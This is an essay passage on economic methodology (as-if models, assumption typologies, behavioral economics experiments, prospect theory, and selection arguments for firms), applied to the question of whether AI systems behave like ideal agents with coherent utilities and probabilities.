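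In papers of the late 1980s, Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition and used the cyclical pattern to estimate how far prices exceed marginal cost. He had to assume that productivity grows at a constant rate, apart from random variation. In 1995, Werner Roeger removed the need for that assumption by subtracting a second productivity measure, based on prices, from Solow's, which cancelled productivity growth out of the equation. Hindriks regards this as progress because each economist managed without an assumption that his predecessor had needed.

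An assumption's kind may also depend on who is using it. Hall believed that productivity shocks were not an important source of economic fluctuations, so for him constant growth was a negligibility assumption. Hindriks points out that economists who think such shocks drive the business cycle could accept the assumption only for tractability, if at all.

Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, separates an assumption from the reason for making it. The assumption that competition is perfect may be false, but the reason for making it must be true. Either departures from perfect competition must be negligible, or the problem must be intractable without the assumption. He would replace Musgrave's category of heuristic assumptions with tractability assumptions. Mäki distinguishes assumptions made as early steps from those made for tractability, because an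 assumption that makes a problem easier may also turn out to be negligible, and then there may be no reason ever to relax it. Mäki seems right, but an assumption that makes a problem tractable can still introduce a large error, as the productivity figures show.

Researchers who infer an AI system's utilities from its choices are in a position like Solow's. They can't observe the utilities, and they usually assume that the choices come from a single ranking because this lets them calculate the utilities. Getting a utility function from that calculation is not evidence that the assumption was true.

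### The ideal-agent model in three forms

Nurmi finds all three kinds of assumption in political scientists' use of the rational actor. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook looked for circumstances, perceptions and values that would make an observed action rational, an approach that treats departures from rationality as negligible. Others restrict the model to certain areas of behavior, leaving out altruism and ritual, or use it only to find out what would happen if people were rational. The assumptions of the ideal-agent model of AI may likewise each need a different defense. The table restates four of them, using Mäki's wider version of a domain assumption.

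| Assumption | Negligibility | Domain | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences are complete and transitive | Gaps and cycles are too rare or slight to affect the predictions | The model applies to systems and choices with few or no gaps and cycles | Start with one complete ranking, then allow gaps, cycles or several rankings |
| The utility function is the same in every context | Changes of wording, task or role shift the utilities too little to affect the predictions | The model applies across contexts in which the utilities stay nearly the same | Start with one utility function, then let it vary with context |
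| Probabilities are consistent | Inconsistencies are too small to change which option ranks highest | The model applies to questions on which the system's probabilities are nearly consistent | Start with consistent probabilities, then model the errors |
| Computation is unlimited | More computation would hardly change what the system chooses | The model applies to problems that the system can solve almost completely | Start with an agent that calculates everything at no cost, then add limits and costs |

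The claims in the negligibility column are indefinite until someone specifies which predictions they apply to. For example, a system with circular preferences among paint colors may still be easy to predict when it books flights.

**Complete and transitive preferences.** Researchers can test transitivity against a tolerance they state in advance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this for seven moral principles, using the probability that a language model judges one violation worse than another. On the lenient standard, the model has a single ranking if its choices agree with that ranking at least half the time for each pair of principles. The strict standard requires nine times in ten. A model that agrees 70 percent of the time passes the lenient test and fails the strict one. Which result matters depends on how serious a wrong prediction would be.

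The source of the errors also matters. Suppose a system has one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent. On the usual models of noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this test and reports violations that no single ranking with independent noise can explain. The paper instead models a system as having several rankings. Anyone who defends the single ranking as a heuristic assumption has to offer a replacement of this sort and show that it predicts better.

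Completeness is harder to test, partly because researchers mean different things by it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts how often a model picks the same option when the options are presented in a different order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the options offered. A model whose choice changes with the order may have a gap in its preferences, but it may also be indifferent, which completeness allows. Researchers could distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option, while a model that has no ranking of the options may still switch between them.

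To test whether a system has the same utility function in every context, researchers have to estimate utilities in one context and use them to predict choices in another. Asking more questions of the same type isn't enough. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes and tests them on pairs left out of the fit. It then uses the rankings in separate experiments on behavior and reports a gap between utility and behavior. A defender could reply that the utilities only cover direct questions about preferences. That is a domain restriction, and it makes the ideal-agent model much less useful, since hardly anyone wants one just to predict answers to questionnaires.

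The defender could also avoid refutation entirely by counting the same outcome in two contexts as two different outcomes. The same move removed the cycle in Jack's preferences.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes three checks for whether a system's probabilities are consistent. An event should have the same probability however it is described, it can't be more probable than a wider event that includes it, and the probabilities of the event and its opposite should add up to 1. Suppose a system gives rain a probability of 70 percent and no rain 40 percent, and treats these as fair prices for bets. It will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 40 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so it spends $1.10 to receive $1. Bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss are called a Dutch book.

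A Dutch book shows only that a model's forecasts are inconsistent, while a negligibility claim is about how large the inconsistency is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure its size by computing the largest guaranteed profit from betting against a model's forecasts. They also report that irrelevant details can increase the inconsistency about tenfold, which would make it hard to say in advance which questions belong to the model's domain.

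An inconsistency in a system's probabilities that guarantees a small loss may or may not matter for predicting its choices. If the system takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30 percent, it will take one whether it acts on the 70 percent it gave for rain or on the 60 percent implied by its other answer. If it takes one only above 65 percent, its choice depends on which number it uses. The system may also not act on the probabilities it reports. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the inconsistency may come from the underlying beliefs or from the method of eliciting them. Researchers therefore need to look at the system's stated probabilities and also at choices that depend on how likely it thinks an event is.

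The assumption of **unlimited computation** is false of every machine. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), an agent generally can't compute the best policy over all possible futures, and it also has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in deciding. For particular tasks, the limits on computation could still have a negligible effect on the system's choice. Researchers can test this by giving the same system more computing time and seeing whether its choice changes, although an unchanged choice may be a mistake that the extra time didn't correct.

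In small problems, researchers can compare a system's choice with the right answer. Simon doubted that an outsider could find a firm's profit maximum, but computers have worked out the best moves in every chess endgame with up to seven pieces. There is no known right answer for running a company for a year, which is closer to what people hope or fear advanced systems will do. If the model works only where the right answer is known, its domain excludes most of the cases that make it interesting.

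Defending each assumption separately may not be enough, because small departures from several of them can add up. Mäki's 2000 paper allows for this with the idea of joint negligibility, the claim that several factors together have a negligible effect. A system might have slightly inconsistent probabilities and utilities that shift slightly with the task. Neither would make much difference to a single choice, but over a thousand steps the two together could lead to an outcome the model did not predict. To test for this, researchers would have to compare whole sequences of actions, not just single choices, with the model's predictions.

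Many people apply the ideal-agent model mainly to systems far more capable than today's. This too is a domain assumption, but no systems in that domain exist yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that direct evidence about a system that does not yet exist is impossible, so extrapolation from known systems has to rely on accepted theories and idealizations. Licensing authorities routinely judge unbuilt engineering designs this way, but they can draw on predecessors, evidence about components and mature theory. For the ideal-agent model, the predecessors are existing AI systems, which could provide evidence in the form of a trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that, across 20 AI models, the more capable ones had fewer preference cycles. Such a trend supports the domain assumption only if it also appears in the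 choices that the ideal-agent model is supposed to predict and there is some reason to expect it to continue.

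## What behavioral economics found, and whether its own models are more realistic

In 1953, the year of Friedman's essay, the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people find natural but that no utility function can fit. Behavioral economics, the study of how actual choices depart from the textbook model, grew largely out of later experiments in which psychologists gave groups of people choices like these. Because Friedman's claim was never about what managers think, he could set aside surveys of them more easily than these experiments, which are about what people choose.

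### Choices that no utility function fits

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university faculty a version of Allais's example with moderate sums. In one problem, people chose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the other, they chose between a 34 percent chance of 2,400 and a 33 percent chance of 2,500. The median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

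Seventy-two people answered each problem. In the first, 82 percent took the certain 2,400, and in the second, 83 percent took the chance of 2,500. Kahneman and Tversky report that 61 percent did both. (If the same 72 people answered both problems, the separate percentages imply at least 65 percent, so perhaps some people answered only one.)

Suppose someone made both majority choices, and set the utility of nothing at 0. The first choice implies

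u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400).

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500).

The second choice implies the opposite, that 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400). No utility function satisfies both, however cautious the person is.

The first problem is the second with a 66 percent chance of 2,400 added to both options. According to the independence axiom, adding the same thing to both can't change which is better. But here the addition makes one option certain, and Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give extra weight to certainty. They found the same pattern when they gave 95 people a simpler pair of problems. Eighty percent preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. But when both chances were a quarter as large, 65 percent preferred the 20 percent chance of 4,000 to the 25 percent chance of 3,000.

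The description of a choice also mattered. Another 141 people imagined a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. If it continued, they would get either 3,000 for certain or an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and they had to choose before the game began. The options were again, overall, a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, but now 78 percent of people chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the opening stage because it was the same for both options. This result counts against expected utility and any other theory in which only the final outcomes and their probabilities matter.

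All these choices were hypothetical, which Kahneman and Tversky admitted was a weakness. They argued that the alternatives were no better, since field data allow only crude tests and laboratory gambles tend to involve small stakes and much repetition. They got essentially the same results when they gave problems to groups in Stockholm and Michigan. Still, their argument depends on people knowing roughly what they would do if the money were real.

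### Preference reversals

If a person has one utility function, they should put a higher price on whichever of two bets they prefer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In a typical pair, one bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the other had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

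In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students reported preferences just as strong when they reversed themselves as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

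Suppose a student chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but would sell the safer bet for as little as $4 and the riskier one for no less than $6. If we take these answers at face value, her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $5, and $5 to the safer bet.

In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Lichtenstein and Slovic told them that a spin of the wheel would produce an offer for each bet. A student would sell the bet if the offer was at least the price she had named, and otherwise play it. Under this rule, a student who maximizes expected utility can only hurt herself by naming a price above or below what the bet is worth to her. Even so, the students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 32 percent of cases, and did the opposite in 5 percent. Some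 of these reversals may reflect misstated prices rather than circular preferences, but only if the students who misstated them were not maximizing expected utility.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually not far enough, and that people have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The more the riskier bet's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher, but the ratio of the prizes had almost no effect on their choices. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

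The economists Grether and Plott (1979) wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They thought the psychologists' finding, taken at face value, was worse than a failure of transitivity, because it suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even simple choices. Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals persisted through every variation in method that Grether and Plott tried. In 1996, Grether and James Cox made reversals less common, which bears on whether market experience corrects such choices, a question for a later section.

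### Mugs

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested whether owning something changes how much a person values it. They ran markets in a class of 44 Cornell students. The students first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a different value for each student. Theory predicted 11 trades in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10.

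The experimenters then gave half the students a coffee mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. Since they handed out the mugs without regard to who liked mugs, about half of the 22 mugs should have ended up with a new owner. But in four rounds, any of which could be the one that counted, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The gap did not shrink over the rounds. The tokens had changed hands easily under almost the same rules, so confusion or the trouble of trading can't explain the gap.

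Another experiment, with 77 students, included a group of "choosers," who said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. An owner deciding whether to sell faces the same two outcomes, yet the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Buyers, who had to spend their own money, valued it at $2.87. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to give up a mug, not from buyers' reluctance to pay. Kahneman and colleagues call the extra value that comes with ownership the endowment effect and attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

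### Rabin's theorem

Economists usually explain why someone refuses a favorable bet by saying that each additional dollar is worth a little less to her than the one before. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation leads to absurd conclusions when the bet is small. Suppose Ann would refuse a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $110, no matter how wealthy she was. If she maximizes the expected utility of her wealth, and additional dollars are never worth more to her than earlier ones, she must also refuse a coin flip to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, however large.

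We can show this with a little arithmetic. Let one unit be the utility to Ann of the next $110 above her present wealth. She would still refuse the small bet if she were $110 richer, so the $110 after that is worth no more to her than the $100 just below it. Those $100 are the upper part of the first $110, so they are worth at most 100/110 of a unit. The second $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the third at most (10/11)², and so on. However long we continue, the total never exceeds

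1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

By the same reasoning, each further $110 she loses lowers her utility by at least 1.1 times as much as the $110 before it. The first $110 lowers it by at least 1.1 units and the second by at least 1.21. Losing nine of these amounts, or $990, lowers it by at least 14.9 units in total. She gains at most 11 units if she wins the large bet and loses more than 14 if she loses it, so she refuses it.

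The result doesn't depend much on whether Ann would accept the small bet if she were very rich, as a billionaire presumably would. Suppose she refuses it only while her wealth is between $1,000 below and $11,000 above its present level. The same arithmetic shows that she must still refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain $5 million.

An economist who fits a utility function to Ann's refusal of the small bet will wrongly predict that she refuses very favorable large ones. One who fits it to her choices about large bets will wrongly predict that she accepts the small one. Rabin's theorem is therefore a problem even for someone who accepts everything Friedman said about assumptions, because it shows, without reference to what goes on in Ann's head, that the theory can't predict both of these ordinary choices.

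According to Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that Rabin's result is a problem for the expected utility of wealth but not of income. If Ann's utility depends on what she gains or loses, her refusal of the small bet is evidence about her utility curve near zero but not much evidence about the rest of it. This saves the axioms by changing what counts as an outcome. Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine they had been given 1,000, and 84 percent of them preferred a further 500 for certain to an even chance of a further 1,000. They asked another 68 people to imagine they had been given 2,000, and 69 percent preferred an even chance of losing 1,000 to a certain loss of 500. Counting the money they had been given, both groups were choosing between a certain 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. A theory can fit these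 answers by treating the two choices as different, but whoever uses it then has to specify what counts as a gain.

Dropping the independence axiom is not enough either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to theories of choice under risk that do not use expected utility. Rabin suspected that people refuse small bets mainly because of loss aversion.

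### What the experiments refute

In Musgrave's terms, the Allais-type choices refute the negligibility assumption that violations of independence are too rare to matter when we predict choices between gambles. Applying the theory only where no option is certain, which would be a domain assumption, wouldn't remove the violations. Of 66 people, 86 percent preferred a 90 percent chance of 3,000 to a 45 percent chance of 6,000, but when Kahneman and Tversky made the chances 0.2 percent and 0.1 percent, 73 percent preferred the 6,000. The domain would also have to exclude very small probabilities, which are common in decisions about insurance and safety.

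Preference reversals refute the assumption that the way we elicit a preference has a negligible effect on it. An economist could avoid them by applying the theory only to choices, not to the prices people put on things, but prices are a large part of what economists want to predict.

A domain assumption works better as a defense of the standard theory for the endowment effect, because the experiments that found the effect also support the assumption. Owning a token, which could only be exchanged for cash, didn't change how people valued it, and Kahneman and colleagues don't expect ownership to matter for goods held for resale. They expect it to matter when people sell something they bought to use and can't easily replace, such as a ticket to a sold-out event. The standard theory may therefore be accurate for a shopkeeper but not for her customers.

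Rabin's theorem refutes the assumption that one utility function for wealth covers both small and large stakes. Economists could still apply expected utility to high-stakes decisions alone, such as how to invest a pension. They would then have to estimate people's attitudes to risk from those rare decisions, since most of the choices they can observe involve small amounts.

A more general defense is that the theory doesn't apply to laboratory choices. On this view, it is meant for people who face a familiar problem, have something real at stake and have had a chance to learn from their mistakes, not for students answering strange questions once. This defense has some merit, since Friedman's billiard player was an expert. Researchers who put similar gambles to language models have to consider it too.

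But the defense can't cover everything economists have used expected utility for. In 1948 Friedman and Savage applied it to ordinary people who buy insurance and lottery tickets. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy they found barely worth buying, then offered them a variant at half the premium. If damage occurred, there was an even chance that they would either pay the other half and be covered, or get their money back and bear the loss. Anyone who is risk-averse in the textbook sense should buy this variant, since it gives half the protection and paying the first half of a premium hurts less than paying the second. Eighty percent of the students turned it down. The question is hypothetical and rather odd, but the theory was supposed to explain decisions about insurance.

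The as-if defense is more plausible for market prices, which were Friedman's main concern in 1953. To apply it to prices, economists need to explain how markets remove or outweigh the errors of the people in them.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed their own theory to replace expected utility as a description of what people do. In prospect theory, a person first edits the options, for example by rounding probabilities, dropping whatever the options have in common, and treating outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now. They then evaluate what is left. A gamble that gives x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing has the value

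V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

The function v gives the value of a gain or loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) summarize its shape as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. So the second $100 won adds less value than the first, the second $100 lost hurts less than the first, and losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. The function π turns each probability into a decision weight, which is generally lower than the probability except when the probability is small. If a gamble is certain to bring at least y and brings the larger gain x with probability p, its value is v(y) + π(p)[v(x) − v(y)], so the weight applies only to the extra value of getting x instead of y.

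The weights can account for the Allais-type choices. Suppose v is the amount won, and the weights for 33, 34 and 66 percent are 0.32, 0.325 and 0.60. In the first problem, the gamble is worth 0.32 × 2,500 + 0.60 × 2,400 = 2,240, which is less than the certain 2,400. In the second, the 33 percent chance of 2,500 is worth 0.32 × 2,500 = 800, and the 34 percent chance of 2,400 is worth 0.325 × 2,400 = 780. In both problems, the majority chose the option with the higher value. This result depends on the weights for 34 and 66 percent adding up to less than 1, which makes a certain prize worth more than the combined value of a 34 percent chance and a 66 percent chance of winning it.

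Loss aversion can explain Ann's choices. If she gives losses twice the weight of gains, she refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110, because the loss counts as $200. She accepts an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain $3,000, because the loss counts as only $2,000. The mug owners asked for a little more than twice what the choosers did, which is about what we would expect if they felt the sale as a loss. Preference reversals are harder to explain, because the theory gives each bet a single value unless being asked for a selling price shifts the reference point.

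Prospect theory achieves this accuracy but has drawbacks. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that it implies people will have circular preferences and even choose plainly worse options, though they expected people to correct these choices if they noticed. Its predictions can also depend on the order in which people edit, or simplify, the options. In their example, one gamble offers a 20 percent chance of 500 and a 49 percent chance of 101, and another offers a 15 percent chance of 500 and a 51 percent chance of 99. If a person rounds the second part of each to a 50 percent chance of 100, the first gamble looks plainly better, but without rounding it doesn't. In their 1992 revision, Tversky and Kahneman applied the weights to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount.

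### Berg and Gigerenzer's charge

*As-If Behavioral Economics* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2010) argues that prospect theory is as much an as-if model as the expected utility theory it replaced, although behavioral economists often promise more realistic assumptions. To follow prospect theory literally, a person would have to transform every probability and every outcome of a gamble, multiply each transformed probability by its transformed outcome, add up the products, repeat this for every other gamble, and pick the one with the highest total. This takes more calculation than expected utility theory requires, and hardly anyone thinks people do it.

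Berg and Gigerenzer see prospect theory as the latest stage of a long "repair program." Mathematicians once thought that a reasonable person would choose the gamble with the highest average payoff. The St. Petersburg paradox describes a game that has an infinite average payoff but that nobody would pay much to play. In response, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with its utility. After Allais's example, Kahneman and Tversky replaced the probabilities as well. At each stage, theorists still multiplied values by weights and added the results, but they changed the values or the weights.

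Berg and Gigerenzer make the same complaint about two other well-known models. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt account for fairness by adding terms to a person's utility for having more or less than others. David Laibson accounts for impatience with a parameter that reduces the weight of all future consumption. Both models still require a person to score all the available options and choose the best. Berg and Gigerenzer add that extra parameters always improve a model's fit to data it has already seen, so a better fit doesn't show that the model is right. The proper test is to fix the parameters and predict new choices. They cite Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, who complained that Fehr and Schmidt's estimates differ from one data set to another. If someone adds parameters to the ideal-agent model to accommodate an AI system's inconsistent choices, the new model should have to pass the same test.

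The charge is largely right about prospect theory's formula but somewhat unfair about its editing phase. It is a claim about mental processes that people ignore what two options share and think in terms of gains and losses, and the two-stage game and the imaginary bonuses are evidence for it. In Lehtinen's terms, prospect theory is more accurate than expected utility and, in these respects, more realistic. Its unrealistic part is the arithmetic, which it shares with expected utility.

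### The priority heuristic

Berg and Gigerenzer want economists to study how people actually decide, and to ask how well their methods suit the environments in which they use them. Gigerenzer, with Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig, had proposed such a method for gambles in 2006, the priority heuristic. For gambles that involve only gains, it works as follows:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better one.
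2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble in which the worst outcome is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the better best outcome. If these are equal, take the one in which the best outcome is more likely.

In Kahneman and Tversky's first problem, the worst outcomes are 2,400 and nothing. They differ by far more than 250, a tenth of the largest prize, so the rule picks the certain 2,400. In the second, both worst outcomes are nothing, with probabilities of 66 and 67 percent. These probabilities are too close to decide the choice, so the rule picks the chance of 2,500. It predicts the majority choice in both problems without weighing one feature of a gamble against another. With the same thresholds, it also predicts the majority choices between 3,000 and 4,000, and between 3,000 and 6,000.

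Its record elsewhere is disputed. The rule ignores every outcome between the worst and the best, and experiments, including those of Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch, suggest that people don't. It can also favor a sure thing too readily. Given a choice between $11 for certain and a 99 percent chance of $20, the rule selects the $11, because the worst outcomes, $11 and nothing, differ by more than $2. Most people probably wouldn't make that choice. The rule's inventors apply it only when neither gamble is clearly superior and neither has an average payoff at least twice the other's. This example is within those limits, since the gamble's average payoff is $19.80, less than twice $11.

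### Whether simple rules are as-if models too

In a 2024 defense of as-if models, Moscati argued that the priority heuristic is itself an as-if model, and his best argument rests on those limits. To know whether to use the rule, a person would first have to work out and compare the average payoffs of both gambles, which is much of the calculation the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. People would also have to find a tenth of the largest prize, and Moscati doubts that anyone notices themselves doing so.

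Moscati thinks the problem is general. Some rules are simple enough for people to follow, such as choosing the gamble with the best worst outcome, but they don't account well for what people choose in experiments. Rules that do better tend to need more calculation. Taken literally, one rule for choosing between an earlier and a later payment requires a formula with five parameters. He concludes that the leading traditional, behavioral and heuristic models are all as-if models.

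Someone might reply that people do these calculations unconsciously. Moscati answers that our only evidence for the calculations would then be people's choices, as with an as-if model. But choices don't seem to be the only evidence available. Psychologists can also record which numbers a person looks at, in what order and for how long, and a rule that stops at the worst outcomes predicts a different pattern from one that weighs everything. Introspection is weak evidence either way, since people can't report how they recognize a face, even though some process in them must do it.

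Moscati does not think any of this is a reason to give up the models. Economists, psychologists and advocates of simple rules describe the mind in incompatible ways, and he sees no good basis yet for deciding which of the things they describe exist. He compares decision theory with quantum physics, where rival accounts of what lies behind the observations also coexist, and accepts that a future theory might deserve to be taken literally. Until then, he would judge models by how well they describe, predict or help to control choices.

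This resembles Friedman's view, but Moscati thinks that treating theories purely as tools for prediction leaves out the explanations that decision theorists also want. He holds that a false story about a mechanism can still explain, because it helps theorists organize what they know and work out how choices would differ if part of the mechanism were different.

A false story is most likely to mislead in that last use. Suppose a government wants to know whether people would choose different insurance if companies wrote "1 in 100" instead of "1 percent." The new wording might well change their choices if they overweight small probabilities because they misread percentages, but it probably wouldn't if they do so because they dread being the unlucky one. Prospect theory's weighting function can be the same in both cases.

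## How competition selects firms, and how training selects AI systems

If people's own choices violate expected utility, something else has to make markets behave as if everyone maximized. Friedman thought that competition did this for firms. In his account, a firm prospers and can expand if its decisions are close to those of a well-informed maximizer, whether its manager acted from habit, by chance or for some other reason. Otherwise, it loses resources and survives only if someone puts in money from outside. After a while, the firms still in business look like profit maximizers, even if nobody in them tried to maximize anything. Friedman therefore thought economists could accept the hypothesis that firms maximize profits, largely because it sums up what a firm has to do to survive.

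The same argument might apply to AI systems, since training strengthens some of their behavior and weakens the rest. The first question is how far the argument holds for firms.

### Survivors and maximizers

Friedman noted that his view resembled that of the economist Armen Alchian. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian doubted that "maximize profits" is even a usable instruction when the future is uncertain. Suppose one investment has a higher average profit and another has less risk of a large loss. A manager can prefer one range of outcomes to the other, but nobody can say in advance which investment will earn more.

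Alchian asked what would happen if nobody tried to maximize. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict that, after a while, only the travelers on that road will still be moving. If the gasoline is moved to another road, travelers stranded there can move again and those on the old road run out, although nobody has changed course.

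Alchian used this reasoning to answer surveys like Lester's. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor and more capital now have lower costs than their rivals, and more of them survive. The industry's average ratio of labor to capital therefore falls, as the textbook predicts.

This supports predictions about the direction of change, but it doesn't show that the surviving firms come close to maximizing profits. In Alchian's account, a firm survives by making positive profits, which only requires doing better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. He thought that an economist who expects firms to converge on the best possible response "may be pushing his luck too far." Friedman made the stronger claim that surviving firms do come close to maximizing profits,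 and the as-if defense depends on that claim.

Long survival isn't good evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, perhaps a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. An observer who met only those players might well credit them with skill, though they lasted by chance. To judge whether a hundred-year-old company owes its age to good management, we would need to know how many companies started with it and what risks they took.

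### What competition has to work with

Selection can make a population of firms look like profit maximizers only if the firms differ, their ways of doing business last, their success depends on profit, and the process has enough time. Friedman takes all four conditions for granted.

Competition can only select among practices that some firm has tried, so firms have to differ for selection to work. If every firm in an industry sets prices by the same customary markup, none will be selected for having found a better one. Alchian pointed out that if enough people bet at random on eight horse races, someone will pick all eight winners. It is much less likely that someone will find the best way to run an airline by chance.

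In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter stressed that selection requires traits to last. Friedman had allowed that a firm's behavior might come from "random chance." But if firms pick their prices at random every year, the one that hits on the best price this year is no more likely than its rivals to do so next year. Its profits help it expand, but its expansion doesn't make good pricing more common. Selection among firms therefore needs something to preserve and pass on traits, as genes do in biology. Alchian proposed imitation, with innovation in place of mutation, though he knew that imitators often can't tell which feature of a successful firm to copy. Winter proposed the rules and habits by which firms make decisions.

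Habits do last, but this leads to another of Winter's objections, which is that competition makes firms resemble maximizers only under the conditions they have already met. Suppose that raising the price by 1 percent reduces a firm's sales by 5 percent. The most profitable price is then 25 percent above marginal cost, and firms that always add 25 percent do best. If customers become less sensitive to price, so that the same increase reduces sales by only 3 percent, the best markup rises to 50 percent. A real maximizer would raise its price, but the surviving firms would go on adding 25 percent until firms with a different habit outgrew them.

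Success also has to depend on profit. Friedman assumed that profitable firms expand, but Winter observed that they may not want to, and an owner can spend the profits instead of reinvesting them. A firm with a monopoly or a government subsidy can survive for decades despite poor decisions. Edith Penrose argued in 1952 that the analogy with biology misled economists. Animals always compete because they produce more young than the food supply can feed. Competition among firms stays intense only if people keep starting new ones in the hope of profit. She therefore thought Alchian's argument needed the profit motive, though it was meant to work without any assumption about motives. She added that firms change their surroundings as well as adapt to them. Alchian replied the next year that he had used the biology only to help explain the theory. His reply addresses her objection to the analogy,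 but not her point that competition depends on the profit motive.

Selection can also be too slow. If maximizers make up a tenth of an industry and grow 1 percent a year faster than everyone else, they need about 220 years to become half of it. If they grow 10 percent a year faster, they need about 23 years. A firm could speed up the process by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this generally leads to the best policy. He compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its last change was an improvement, because this year's result isn't comparable with last year's.

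### The bettor who survives

Even when all these conditions hold, competition may favor something other than the maximizer in the textbook. A simple betting game shows why.

Suppose a woman can repeatedly stake any part of her wealth on an even-money bet that she wins 60 percent of the time. Each dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average, so she maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything every round. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰ (about 6.2) times her starting wealth. But she has any money left only if she wins all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

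If she stakes 20 percent instead, each win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8. With six wins and four losses she ends with 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22 times her original wealth, which is growth of about 2 percent a round. For a stake of any fraction f, the long-run growth rate is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

and this is highest when f is 0.2. John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out the general rule in 1956. Bolder bettors do worse in the long run, and someone who stakes 40 percent slowly loses money on a bet that favors her.

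Staking everything maximizes expected utility for someone whose utility is her wealth, and staking 20 percent maximizes it for someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. If we looked only at those who had survived a long series of such bets, we would find people who bet as if they had logarithmic utility, whatever they had wanted from their money. Some of them might simply have liked to bet 20 percent, without ever having thought about it.

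Which group holds more money also depends on how long we wait. Suppose 1,000 people stake all their money each round and another 1,000 stake a fifth of theirs. After ten rounds, about six of the bold bettors still have money. Each has 1,024 times the original sum, and together they hold about four times as much as all the cautious bettors. After twenty rounds, the chance that any bold bettor still has money is less than 4 percent.

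### When markets select maximizers, and which ones

Economists have since replaced the informal argument with theorems, and the answers depend heavily on the conditions.
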